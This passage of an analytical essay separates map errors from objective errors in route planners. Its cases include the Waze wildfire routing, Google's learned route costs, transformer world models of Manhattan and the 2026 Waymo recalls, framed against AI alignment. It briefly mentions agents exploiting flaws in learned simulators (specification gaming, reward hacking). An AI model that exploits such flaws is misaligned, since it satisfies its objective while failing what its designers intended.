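The closest parallel in AI research is an agent that learns a simulator from recorded data and then plans inside it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a maze in which the learned model lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. Such errors cluster where training data are thin, much as map errors probably cluster on back roads. *RENEW* proposes to repair the model by asking people to compare pairs of simulated runs. People asked which run is more realistic will reject the one that goes through the wall, but they may choose it if asked which does better at the task. A tester who reviews routes on a screen could make the same mistake by preferring the 12-minute bridge to the 20-minute ring road.

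In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, their models initially predicted 87.6 per cent of moves correctly. After 1,600 comparisons, accuracy rose to 97.2 per cent when the method concentrated on moves where the model was uncertain, and to 93.2 per cent when it did not. However, the answers came from a program with access to the true maze rather than from people. The experiment also measured only accuracy and uncertainty, and did not test whether an agent stopped walking through walls. Lists of specification gaming include simulator bugs too, but often in cases where the agent acts in the simulator itself.

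How far ahead a planner looks also matters. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon, the number of steps within which two models cannot reverse a ranking by more than a margin ε in both directions:

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for any single step, and ε is measured in units of the most reward available in one step. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. For a phantom bridge, the map marks an impossible crossing as certain, so δ = 1 and the horizon falls to 2. The formula assumes limited rewards and gives later steps less weight, so it doesn't apply directly to a route that never arrives. But it shows that one very wrong segment can ruin a guarantee that would survive small errors across the whole map.

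Planning only a short distance ahead and replanning frequently can keep such errors in check. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which tests a method for planning in a learned model, reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright. The paper tentatively credits this to a short horizon and a new plan at every step, and adds that models of other environments may be less accurate. A router, by contrast, plans the whole trip at once. It can replan when the driver leaves the route, but if it registers only the car's new position and not the missing bridge, it may send the driver back to the same crossing.

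## When map and objective are hard to separate: traffic speeds and learned costs

The tests so far assume that the stored map contains facts about the roads and the cost function contains preferences. In some routers, the two aren't clearly separated. A traffic speed can stand in for facts that nobody recorded, costs fitted to past trips can compensate for a mistake in the map, and a neural network trained only on directions has no separate map to check.

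### Empty streets near a fire

On 6 December 2017 a wildfire in the Bel Air area of Los Angeles closed parts of Interstate 405, and thousands of drivers looked for other routes through the hills. Some followed Waze, a Google-owned navigation app that relies heavily on user reports, towards the flames. According to Inverse's *California Fires* (2017) and several other news reports, the apps favoured roads where traffic was light because a fire was burning nearby.

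When a freeway jams, a router that uses live traffic raises the freeway's stored travel time. The time for a hillside street stays low, either because the few cars on it are moving freely or because there are no cars and the router uses the usual speed. The router therefore treats an empty street as fast, even if it is empty because the police have closed it.

Whether the low time is a map error depends on the state of the street:

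| The street | Stored speed | Real-road score | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police are turning cars back | Irrelevant, since no car gets through | Never arrives | The map lacks the closure |
| Open, but smoke has slowed the traffic | Too high | Later than forecast | The map has the wrong speed |
| Open, clear and close to the fire | Correct | As forecast | The objective has no place for danger |

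A reporter on the way to cover the fires ran into the first situation, a map error. According to USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017), the reporter asked Waze for a route to the Getty Center, a museum, because the usual freeway was closed. The app suggested Bellagio Road in Bel Air, where a police officer was stopping cars because the road led into the fire. Another driver wrote on Twitter that Waze had told him he could save 8 minutes by driving through a wildfire. He didn't say whether the street was still open. If it was, and the saving was real, better traffic data would have made no difference, and the fault was in the objective.

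In reply, Waze spokeswoman Chelsea Russo told USA Today that the company had worked hard on Wednesday afternoon to update its maps. She also said that the fires were moving so fast that Waze had trouble keeping up, according to Carrier Management (2017), an insurance trade publication. Carrier Management reported on the Thursday that Waze had marked about 150 road segments as closed, while USA Today put the number at about 110. The count was probably still rising, since Waze gave the figure of 110 and promised "more updates every minute" in a message included in Slate's *Can You Trust Waze During an Emergency Like the California Wildfires?* (2017).

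Some of the delay may have come from Waze's rules. One user complained that the app wouldn't let him mark the freeway as closed because he wasn't in the area. Such a rule presumably keeps out false reports, but during an evacuation the people it allows to report closures are leaving the area.

Adding the new closures was sensible, but it doesn't show whether the fault was in the map or the objective. A closure changes the route whether the map lacked a police cordon or the objective ignored danger, so rerunning the planner with only the closure added would suggest a map error in both cases. A better test would use an open street inside the fire area, with both facts recorded in the planner's data. Google had fire data, which its web search displayed on a crisis map built from California's public records. But on the Thursday, USA Today found that Waze, Google Maps and Apple Maps all suggested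 similar routes to the town of Santa Paula, and none mentioned the fire. Waze's route used many back roads, but the newspaper couldn't tell whether this was an attempt to avoid the fire.

A map error misdirected the drivers whom police turned back. The lack of any penalty for danger was probably a second, underlying fault, although nobody outside these companies has seen their cost functions.

### Snow on the way out of Big Bear

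Mashable's *Out of traffic, into a ditch* (2019) describes a similar problem with snow. In February 2019, a couple named Rachael and Thomas were leaving the Californian ski town of Big Bear. They found heavy traffic on the way to the highway and checked both Waze and Apple Maps. Apple Maps suggested an unusual route. The road narrowed, the snow got deeper, and they saw a sign that the road was unpaved. Rachael walked through a foot and a half of snow to look for a paved road. More cars then arrived, apparently sent by their own apps, and a man in a Jeep with snow tyres made a path for them all.

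The stored time was for an ordinary car driving the road unaided, but theirs got through only with help. If the objective is the fewest minutes, this looks like a map error. Mashable notes that the road might have been a good alternative without the unusually heavy snow, so the permanent record may have been accurate, with only the snow missing. But Rachael also said she would rather have taken the paved way, however much longer it took, which is a complaint about the objective. If Apple's map recorded the road as unpaved, a heavy penalty for unpaved roads would have kept her on the main road even though the router had no data on the snow. Apple declined to comment.

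The case also shows how much depends on what a router assumes about a road when nobody has reported on it. Maiyan Bino, who led crisis response at Waze, said of road conditions that "if it wasn't reported, we're not going to have it". Mashable contrasts this with the California Highway Patrol, which recommends only roads that it knows are passable. The difference could be one of belief or of preference. Suppose the jammed main road takes 90 minutes. The side road takes 40 minutes if it is passable and 360 if the car gets stuck, which happens with probability *p*. Its average time is

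40(1 − p) + 360p = 40 + 320p

minutes, which is less than 90 as long as *p* is below about 16 per cent. A router that stores only the 40 minutes behaves as if *p* were zero. If its objective is the fewest minutes on average, the missing probability is a gap in the map, because the objective already counts the lost hours. But being stuck in the snow may be worse than six hours of ordinary driving. If the designers add a charge of 600 minutes for it, the side road is the better choice only when *p* is below about 5 per cent. The patrol's advice would make sense with a high estimate of *p* or with a large charge for getting stuck, and the advice alone doesn't show which of them lies behind it.

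The diagnosis also depends on how the company describes its objective. In 2019 a Waze spokesperson told Mashable that the app directs drivers to the "most efficient, safest route". If Waze's stated objective already included safety in 2017, a clear street beside a wildfire was in reality a bad route by that objective, and the fault would lie in the map or the cost function rather than the stated objective.

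### Costs that Google learned from trips

A programmer who wants a router to consider rough surfaces or narrow lanes has to guess how many minutes each is worth. Researchers at Google tried to learn these costs from the routes that people drove. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the method. Inverse reinforcement learning means working backwards from what someone does to the preferences that would explain it. In outline, it goes like this:

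1. Start with a hand-made cost for every road segment, made up of the predicted driving time and penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads.
2. Take a recorded trip, and calculate which routes the current costs make likely between the same two points.
3. Make a segment cheaper if drivers used it more than the costs predicted, and dearer if they used it less.
4. Repeat this with other trips, 110 million in all. Then store the final cost of each segment and answer drivers' requests with an ordinary graph search.

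The costs depend partly on general features of a road, such as its length, surface, speed limit and type. The best version, which has 360 million parameters, also gives each segment its own adjustment. Training pushes these adjustments towards zero unless the trips support them.

To measure the gain, the researchers counted how often the router's choice exactly matched the route that a driver took. These are the worldwide figures for cars:

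| Cost function | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Predicted driving time only | 38.9% |
| Driving time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% |
| Learned costs | 49.6% |

The paper reports this as a 15.9 per cent improvement over the hand-tuned version, and a 24.1 per cent improvement for two-wheelers such as mopeds, where data were available only in some regions. These figures measure agreement with drivers and don't show that the new routes were quicker, safer or more lawful.

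The paper also contains an example of a learned cost that compensates for a false map record. In Nottingham, England, Google's map wrongly marked a road as private property because it had a gate. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), by one of the researchers, explains that Google's systems had treated the gate as a sign that the road might close at times. The router therefore sent drivers on a detour down a narrow street. But the gate was almost never closed, and recorded trips showed drivers regularly using the road without trouble. Training therefore gave that segment a large positive adjustment, which cancelled the penalty for private property, and the router began to use the road.

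The repair changed the cost function rather than the faulty map, so the map presumably still listed the road as private. An investigator who looked only at the new route would find nothing wrong, because the real-road score was good and the shortfall was gone.

In Spokane, the map wrongly marked a road with flexible posts on it as drivable, and training gave that segment a large negative adjustment. In Syracuse, the road was much like the one in Nottingham but was occasionally closed. The learned adjustment makes the Syracuse road attractive, but it is a fixed number that doesn't change on the days the road is closed, so the router still needs a record of the closure.

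A hidden map error can also cause trouble later. Suppose a gated road takes 6 minutes and the detour takes 10. The private-property label adds a 5-minute penalty, which raises the gated road's cost to 11, so the router picks the detour. Training then subtracts 5 minutes, and the router uses the gated road at a cost of 6. A year later, someone corrects the label. This removes the penalty but not the learned reduction, so the road's cost falls to 1 minute, and the router will choose it even over a main road that takes 4. An investigator who reran the request with only the map corrected would still get a bad route, and might blame the correction. To avoid this, the company has to refit the costs whenever it corrects the map.

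Recorded trips also don't show whether a road is wrongly marked private or is a private road on which people trespass. In the trip data, the private road across the farm in Wingate would look much like the gated road in Nottingham. On the Berlin cycle street that most drivers were using illegally, learning from trips might well have lowered the cost of the illegal route. Google also collected the trips while people were using its navigation, so some of them may show only that drivers followed the app's directions. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* acknowledges that, even after careful cleaning of the data, the method will learn some costs that don't reflect what users prefer.

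The adjustments may be more useful for finding map errors than for repairing them. The researchers found the Spokane and Syracuse examples by looking for the largest adjustments in each region, and Barnes says that examining segments whose learned and original costs differ widely can help improve routes. Trip data could in principle expose a collapsed bridge in the same way, since nobody completes a trip across it, but a quiet rural road would provide few trips for training.

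### A Manhattan route model without a map

Google's learned costs are still attached to a road graph that its engineers can inspect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied route models that have no such graph. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the next turn of a taxi trip in Manhattan. Each training example contained a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north-east". Any street map a model learned from these lists would exist only in its internal numbers.

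The researchers took the starting points and destinations from real taxi rides but computed the routes on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes on a graph with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

On ordinary requests, all three did very well. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes used only real streets, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn that it had ranked lowest, and left it to find its way from there. The share of valid routes changed as follows:

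| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

Vafa later described the result more loosely. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, he says that accuracy falls to 67 per cent "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". The published test left every street open and moved the car off its intended route. Closing a street would be a different test and harder to arrange, because these models have no record of a street that anyone could edit. For the same reason, nobody can make one change and rerun the model, as they could with an ordinary router.

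Two trips that reach the same intersection by different routes, with the same destination, should allow the same further turns. Vafa and colleagues also found that the random-walk model got this right only about half the time, and the shortest-route model about a tenth of the time. They then reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in physically impossible directions and would have needed flyovers across other streets. As a check, they reconstructed another map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate, and it was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the model's picture of the city was incoherent, which would make its bad routes a map error.

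Later work has changed the diagnosis for the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside it. They could identify the car's current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. A separate test recovered the correct next intersection for 89.2 per cent of legal moves.

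They also showed that the model uses this map. They edited its internal activity to move the car's encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination, then checked the next turn. In a sample of 200 cases, the model made the correct turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time. It made that turn 8 per cent of the time when they used the code for a random intersection instead, and never without an edit.

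The model lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes, and on long trips the signal for the current intersection gets weak when the car is far from its destination. The code for a wrong intersection can then become stronger and prompt a turn that is legal there but impossible where the car is. A satnav makes the same mistake when it has a good map but places the car on a parallel street. This is a false belief about the world, but it isn't a map error. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal during the trip, the share of test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

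Their explanation also weakens the check with random mistakes, because the model's mistakes aren't random. They are most likely in conditions that were rare in training. A sound map with mistakes of that kind could produce a much stranger reconstruction than one with the same number of random mistakes.

The model trained on shortest routes may actually have had a bad map, because Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of its intersections on the same measure. So the two models probably had different faults, though both produced impossible turns, and this was not clear from their routes alone. Inside the random-walk model, the researchers also found separate signals for the direction of the destination and for how directly to head there. The second signal is close to an adjustable part of the objective, since changing it moved the model between wandering and taking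 nearly the shortest path.

Later papers have tried to train better models on the same task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains the model to predict its own next internal state, and uses a network with more layers than the smaller 2024 model. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, a model of this kind kept to real streets on 97.3 per cent of test trips. A network of the same shape with ordinary training reached 96.7 per cent, so the added goal accounts for little of the improvement on that test. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trains on the shortest routes, has the model predict several turns at once, and reports that it copes better with detours. The 2024 figures therefore apply to particular small models and don't set a limit on what the approach can do.

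Vafa and other colleagues have since proposed a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They repeatedly fit a trained model to small artificial datasets that obey a given set of rules, and look at how it fills in the missing cases. A model that has learned the rules should tend to follow them. The test is more informative than a list of routes because it shows how the model handles new facts, but it doesn't identify which internal part went wrong.

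### Why routes alone cannot settle the question

Outside tests are limited because observed behaviour alone can't rule out any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, paired with a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The pair explains the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward.

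Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Two examples are an agent that wants nothing and just does π, and an agent that wants, at each moment, to do exactly what it does. A realistic account of a person with particular goals and biases is more complicated than either. One can also reverse an explanation with almost no added complexity, by supposing that the agent has the opposite goal and is as bad at pursuing it as it seemed to be good at pursuing the first. They admit that the result depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and claim it only for reasonable languages.

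Their proof takes for granted that the observer knows the environment, so an agent's false beliefs count as part of its planner. A map error is one of those beliefs. All of the following would send a car from O to D over the bridge with the missing span:

| Stored map | Goal | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge open | Arrive in the fewest minutes | Picks the best route |
| Bridge closed | Fewest minutes, with 2 added for a closure | Picks the best route |
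| Bridge closed | Reach the gap in the bridge | Picks the best route |
| Bridge open | Arrive as late as possible | Picks the worst route |

We can't read a person's code, so we have to assume something about how people reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and note that humans must share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. With a route planner, anyone who has the code can read the search and see that it picks the lowest total. That rules out the last row, and the designers' documents rule out the third, which leaves the choice between a wrong map and a wrong cost function.

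Learned costs make that choice harder. Suppose a segment *e* has the record m(e), that general rules *f* turn the record into a cost, and that training adds an individual adjustment θ(e). The search uses only the total:

w(e) = f(m(e)) + θ(e)

Now take a different map, m′, and choose new adjustments:

θ′(e) = θ(e) + f(m(e)) − f(m′(e))

The total for every segment is the same as before, so the two routers will return the same route for every request, as long as neither map gives any segment an infinite cost. No number of test trips can therefore tell the routers apart, even though one may have a false record where the other has a true one.

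Without individual adjustments, the rules must treat all segments with the same record alike. External tests, such as the comparison of cycle streets in Berlin, depend on this consistency, which a cost function with an adjustment for each segment doesn't guarantee.

An investigator with inside access can tell which explanation is right by reading the bridge's record, or by correcting only that record and rerunning the router with the individual adjustments unchanged. The forecast arrival time can help outsiders, because many routers calculate it separately from their penalties. If an app forecasts 12 minutes over the bridge and the crossing is impossible, the forecast was wrong, whatever the router was minimising. If a street near a fire takes exactly as long as the app predicted, the app had the right speed for it and the complaint must concern something else. The forecast is weaker evidence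 about a closure, since a router could record one, apply a small penalty for it and still show 12 minutes. For a neural network like the Manhattan model, the nearest equivalent to changing a record is editing the network's internal activity.

More routes over the same bridge, or more accidents there, don't show whether the map or the objective is at fault. A company's announcement that it has fixed the problem is also weak evidence unless the company says what it changed, because marking the bridge closed in the map and adding a penalty to the objective can both move the route. Even complete access to the code and the map doesn't show what outcome the designers intended. An investigator has to ask them and compare their answer with what they wrote down before the crash.

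## Choosing the repair and the cost of a wrong diagnosis

A repair should correct the cause of the bad route. Whoever makes it should then test it on other trips, because almost any change that moves cars off the bridge will satisfy the person who complained.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Test on other trips |
|---|---|---|
| The stored map lacks the closure | Correct the segment and the feed behind it | Look up other closures that the same feed should have supplied |
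| The map has the closure, but the code charges too little for it | Change the cost function | Request trips across other closures in the map |
| The objective leaves out something that matters | Restate the objective, then change the code to match | Request trips past other streets with the same ban |
| Map, code and objective were all sound | Change the directions, warnings, signs or barriers | Watch what drivers do at the site |

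A correction made only to the segment may not last. If a map editor manually marks the fallen bridge as closed but the next delivery from the feed still lists it as open, the import may undo the edit. The feed has probably missed other closures too.

When the code adds a penalty of only 2 minutes for a closed bridge, the simplest change is to exclude closed segments from the search. But this is suitable only for closures that no car can pass. If a programmer excludes every closed segment, residents of a street open only to local traffic will get no route home.

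Restating the objective takes more thought. For the barred street, the designers could replace "fewest minutes" with "fewest minutes by a lawful route". A fixed penalty only approximates that. With the 400-second penalty from the first section, the planner would still choose the barred street over a lawful route that takes 10 minutes longer. A rule that allows cars on the street only if their trip starts or ends there works however long the detour is.

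If the router chose an open road and the driver misread the directions, as may have happened on the unfinished toll road in Gresik, editing the map won't help, but clearer directions or a solid barrier might. A road authority should put up the barrier without waiting for the diagnosis, because it stops every driver, including one whose phone has an old copy of the map.

### Two wrong repairs on the way from O to D

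Suppose the bridge has fallen, the map still lists it as open, and the router excludes banned streets. The company mistakes this map error for a fault in the objective and adds a 9-minute penalty to every bridge. The bridge route now counts as 12 + 9 = 21 minutes and the ring road still counts as 20, so the router picks the ring road and the complaints stop.

The penalty also sends drivers the long way round when a sound bridge would have saved them less than 9 minutes. If 10,000 trips a day used to save 5 minutes each by crossing such bridges, the penalty adds 50,000 minutes of driving a day, or about 830 hours.

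The bridge penalty also leaves other map errors in place. If a second fallen bridge appears to save 15 minutes, it still appears to save 6 after the penalty, so the router chooses it. The penalty doesn't apply to a link road that is on the map but was never built. Even the first bridge can be chosen again, because its map record is still false. If roadworks add 2 minutes to the ring road, that route takes 22 minutes and the router sends cars back to the fallen bridge.

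The company could also make the opposite mistake. The map correctly shows the bridge as closed, but the router considers only travel time and sends drivers down the barred street. The company treats the complaint as a map error and deletes the street. The next request from O to D returns the ring road, as the designers wanted.

Deleting the street from the map leaves the rule missing everywhere else, so the planner can still use every other barred street as a shortcut. If a second one ran parallel to the first and took 16 minutes, the traffic would move there. The deletion also puts a new error into the map. A resident of the deleted street can't get directions home, and the street will still be missing after someone fixes the objective.

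Local repairs on real streets have a similar weakness, according to *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, a Swiss National Science Foundation article on research at the University of St. Gallen. Eve Schade, Gian-Luca Savino and colleagues searched a database of English-language news and found 90 incidents caused by navigation systems between 2010 and 2023. Half of the traffic disruptions were jams, and a third were heavy vehicles passing through, often on roads too small for them. In most cases people responded by closing a residential street to through traffic or banning a turn. "Cars might disappear from one neighbourhood, but then they reappear in the next," Savino said. Because the research relies on news reports, his statement is an informed judgement, not a measurement of traffic.

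The researchers would prefer companies to change their algorithms, or to tell drivers more about each route and let them choose. A lorry driver could then decide whether to drive through a quiet residential area or spend ten more minutes in a jam. Informing drivers leaves the algorithm's objective unchanged and relies on their goodwill, so it would probably help residents less than changing the algorithm.

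Giving drivers a choice of routes doesn't suit all of the Swiss examples. At Easter, navigation systems send holiday traffic off the jammed A13 near San Bernardino and into the villages. The fault there, if it is one, lies in the planner's objective, and some drivers might choose to stay on the motorway. In Herisau, cars and delivery trucks looking for a residential street keep getting stuck on a steep gravel road that is closed to vehicles. The more likely cause there is a missing or wrong map record, and an app shouldn't offer that road at all.

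### When the map is uncertain and the objective ignores danger

A company may have reason to doubt a bridge without knowing that it has closed. Let *q* be the probability that the bridge between O and D is closed, and suppose again that the router respects street bans. A driver who finds the bridge closed needs 34 minutes in all: 5 to reach the river, 4 to turn round and find another way, 5 to get back to O, and 20 by the ring road. The expected time by the bridge is

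12(1 − q) + 34q = 12 + 22q

minutes, which stays below the ring road's 20 until *q* reaches 8/22, or about 36 per cent. A router that counts only minutes will therefore send drivers to a bridge that has one chance in three of being closed. By its stated objective this is correct, because on average those drivers arrive sooner.

The 34 minutes assume that the driver stops in time. Suppose that a closed bridge has a 5 per cent chance of ending in an unmarked drop that she doesn't see, and that the designers value the harm at 1,000,000 minutes. This adds

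q × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000q

minutes to the cost of the bridge. If *q* is 1 per cent, the harm term is 500 minutes, and the ring road wins easily:

| Chance of closure in the map | What the objective counts | Cost of the bridge route | Route returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minutes | 12 | Bridge |
| 0 | Minutes and danger | 12 | Bridge |
| 1% | Minutes | 12.2 | Bridge |
| 1% | Minutes and danger | 512.2 | Ring road |

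Adding a penalty for danger has no effect while the map lists the bridge as certainly open, because 50,000 × 0 is 0. Correcting the map to show a 1 per cent chance of closure adds only 13 seconds to the bridge route if the objective ignores danger. Protecting the driver therefore takes both changes when a company has received a warning but hasn't yet confirmed it. Once the closure is confirmed and mapped, the bridge route rises to at least 34 minutes, and even a router that minimises only travel time will choose the ring road.

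The choice of route hardly depends on the figure of a million minutes (a little under two years), which people will disagree about. At a *q* of 1 per cent, the ring road is the better route for any figure above about 15,600 minutes, or eleven days.

Designers need to count danger as added minutes because they can't exclude every dangerous route the way they exclude banned streets. Every road carries some risk, so that rule would leave no routes. The ring road's own risk counts too. If the longer drive carried a one-in-a-million chance of an equally bad crash, that risk would add 1 minute to the 20.

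The estimate of *q* also has to differ from bridge to bridge. When the danger is counted, the router accepts this bridge only if *q* is below about 1 in 6,250. A company that cautiously gave every bridge a *q* of 1 per cent would in effect add 500 minutes to each one, a much larger version of the blanket penalty. *q* should be very low for a bridge that cars crossed an hour ago and higher for one that somebody has reported as broken.

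Suppose *q* starts at 1 in 10,000. The bridge route comes to about 17 minutes, so the router uses it. Then a user reports a collapse. In the past, such reports have been 100 times as likely when a bridge really has closed. The report therefore raises *q* to about 1 per cent, and the router switches to the ring road while a map editor checks.

A procedure like this might have mattered in Hickory, if Google did have a resident's report of the collapsed bridge. But if a report is false, every driver loses 8 minutes until the editor has finished, and anyone who wants a quieter street has a reason to file a false one.

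A barrier also changes the calculation. If it cuts the chance of an unseen drop from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent, the harm term at a *q* of 1 per cent falls from 500 minutes to 5, and the bridge becomes the better choice again. The driver may still lose 22 minutes, but she is much less likely to die.

### Better data, more warnings and fewer roads

In November 2025, a year after the Bareilly deaths, Google announced that the National Highways Authority of India will share near real-time data on road closures and repairs (Ramani, 2025, *Google Maps in India*). Ramani, who runs Google Maps in India, adds that traffic police in 18 cities already notify the company of closures and restrictions, and that users there report 150,000 disruptions a day.

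This repair suits a map error because it improves the supply of records as well as individual entries. But the highways data and the police notices cover only national highways and certain cities, so they might well have missed the rural bridge over the Ramganga.

Google is also introducing alerts for accident-prone areas, starting in Gurugram, Cyberabad, Chandigarh and Faridabad. City authorities supply the locations, and the app warns the driver by voice and on the screen as she approaches. Ramani describes these as warnings and doesn't say that the router avoids the areas. If it doesn't, the locations have no effect on the cost function, and the driver gets the warning when she is already on the road, though she can still slow down.

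Ramani gives no figures on whether any of the measures has reduced crashes or bad routes. She also asks users to stay alert and be cautious, but Lin and colleagues note that blanket warnings to pay attention are known to be ineffective. An alert tied to one place should work better, especially for drivers who don't know the area. In Lin and colleagues' sample of navigation accidents, 78 per cent of the drivers whose origin the coders could establish were outside their home region.

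Extra alerts carry some risk of distracting drivers. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents that Lin and colleagues studied, and in five of those the driver was using a feature not needed for navigation, such as map zoom or restaurant search.

Lin and colleagues propose leaving a road segment out of the map until it has good data on a core set of attributes. These should include at least the type of road, such as dirt or asphalt, and the clearance height at any bridge or tunnel. They think that data providers have been adding segments faster than the data needed to route cars over them safely.

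The proposal suits the dirt roads and low bridges in Lin and colleagues' sample. It would do little about a bridge that collapsed after being surveyed, because its surface and height could both be on record. It could also cut off a village whose only road has no recorded surface. A router might avoid that by using roads with incomplete records only for trips that start or end on them. Lin and colleagues drew this advice from past accidents and did not test it on a router, so the number of crashes it would prevent and the number of useful roads it would remove are unknown.

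### Driverless cars on flooded and closed roads

A driverless car can also fail in ways that a phone app can't, because it uses cameras and lasers that can detect a closure missing from its stored map. If it drives into a closed road, the map may have lacked the closure, the perception system may have missed the cones or water, or the driving rules may have responded badly to something the sensors detected.

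Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, issued three recalls of this kind in 2026. American carmakers report recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, it can change the software or withdraw the cars from certain roads without involving customers.

| Recall | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
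| Flooded roads, May | Detected the water, slowed down and drove on | The map and the conditions in which cars may operate |
| Freeway roadworks, June | Missed the closure, or gave another hazard priority | Perception, driving rules and the handling of planned closures |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | Entered closed lanes and kept going | Stopped all freeway rides while it develops a remedy |

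The flood recall has the clearest diagnosis. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Perception had worked, but the driving rules slowed the car when they should have stopped it, much like the code that adds 2 minutes for a missing bridge.

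Waymo's first repair, made the same day, left those rules unchanged. It used weather-related controls and map changes to bar all 3,791 vehicles from operating in more of the conditions in which they might meet a flood on a faster road. In its 11 May letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

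The restriction was a sensible stopgap, since a company can restrict its cars in hours but may need months to write and test a new driving rule. But it depends on predicting the flood. Later in May, a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the weather service had sent a flash-flood advisory. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Rachael Knudsen, a member of the newspaper's staff, got stuck three times on a trip that took two and a half hours instead of 20 minutes. Waymo said one vehicle needed recovery and "a handful" of others were temporarily held up.

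The Atlanta cars may not have had the same fault. Knudsen said that her car drove into one flooded road at normal speed and seemed unable to sense the water ahead, which sounds like a failure of perception. The recall concerned cars that did detect water, and only on faster roads. If she is right, a better rule about when to stop wouldn't have helped on that street, because the car hadn't detected the water. Waymo said that it would improve both its planning for extreme weather and the cars' ability to detect flash floods. It didn't answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood caused by something else, such as a burst water main.

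The freeway cases took several rounds of repair. In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into scheduled roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the cars did not recognize the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction near San Francisco. The report attributes this to the software wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

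That "and/or" covers two different faults. Either a car failed to recognize the roadworks, so its model of the road was wrong, or it recognized them and entered anyway to avoid something else, so its priorities were wrong. Waymo repaired both. Its June software improved recognition, ranked construction zones above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks sooner, which probably means better closure data, and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

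The June repair didn't end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came three days after Waymo had narrowed its operations to keep cars away from freeway closures, according to *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026). *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California then barred the cars from its freeways, and that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city that had them. The state will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault.

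Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. At least 13 cars entered closed roadworks in April and May, and 11 entered closed lanes from 1 October to 9 November. These counts aren't enough to tell whether the June software helped, because a comparison would need the number of freeway miles driven in each period. The recalled fleet also grew, from 3,871 vehicles to 4,488. Because Waymo changed perception, priorities and closure handling together, outsiders can't tell which of the three fell short. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* quotes Waymo as attributing the new incidents to "unusual circumstances", which could describe a fault in any of them.

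Stopping freeway rides will prevent further incidents whatever the cause, but it will slow trips for every passenger who would have used an open freeway. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when Rivers wrote on 30 November.

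## How writers on AI alignment draw the line, and where they merge the two

Misalignment usually means an AI system's failure to behave or aim as people intend, and discussions of it sometimes use navigation apps as examples. Writers disagree about whether failures caused by mistaken beliefs count, as when an app with a wrong map sends a car to the edge of a broken bridge, where nobody wanted it to go. Some definitions of misalignment, and of related terms such as specification gaming and reward hacking, include such failures, while others treat a system with a sound aim and a wrong map as simply mistaken.

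### The case for a single category

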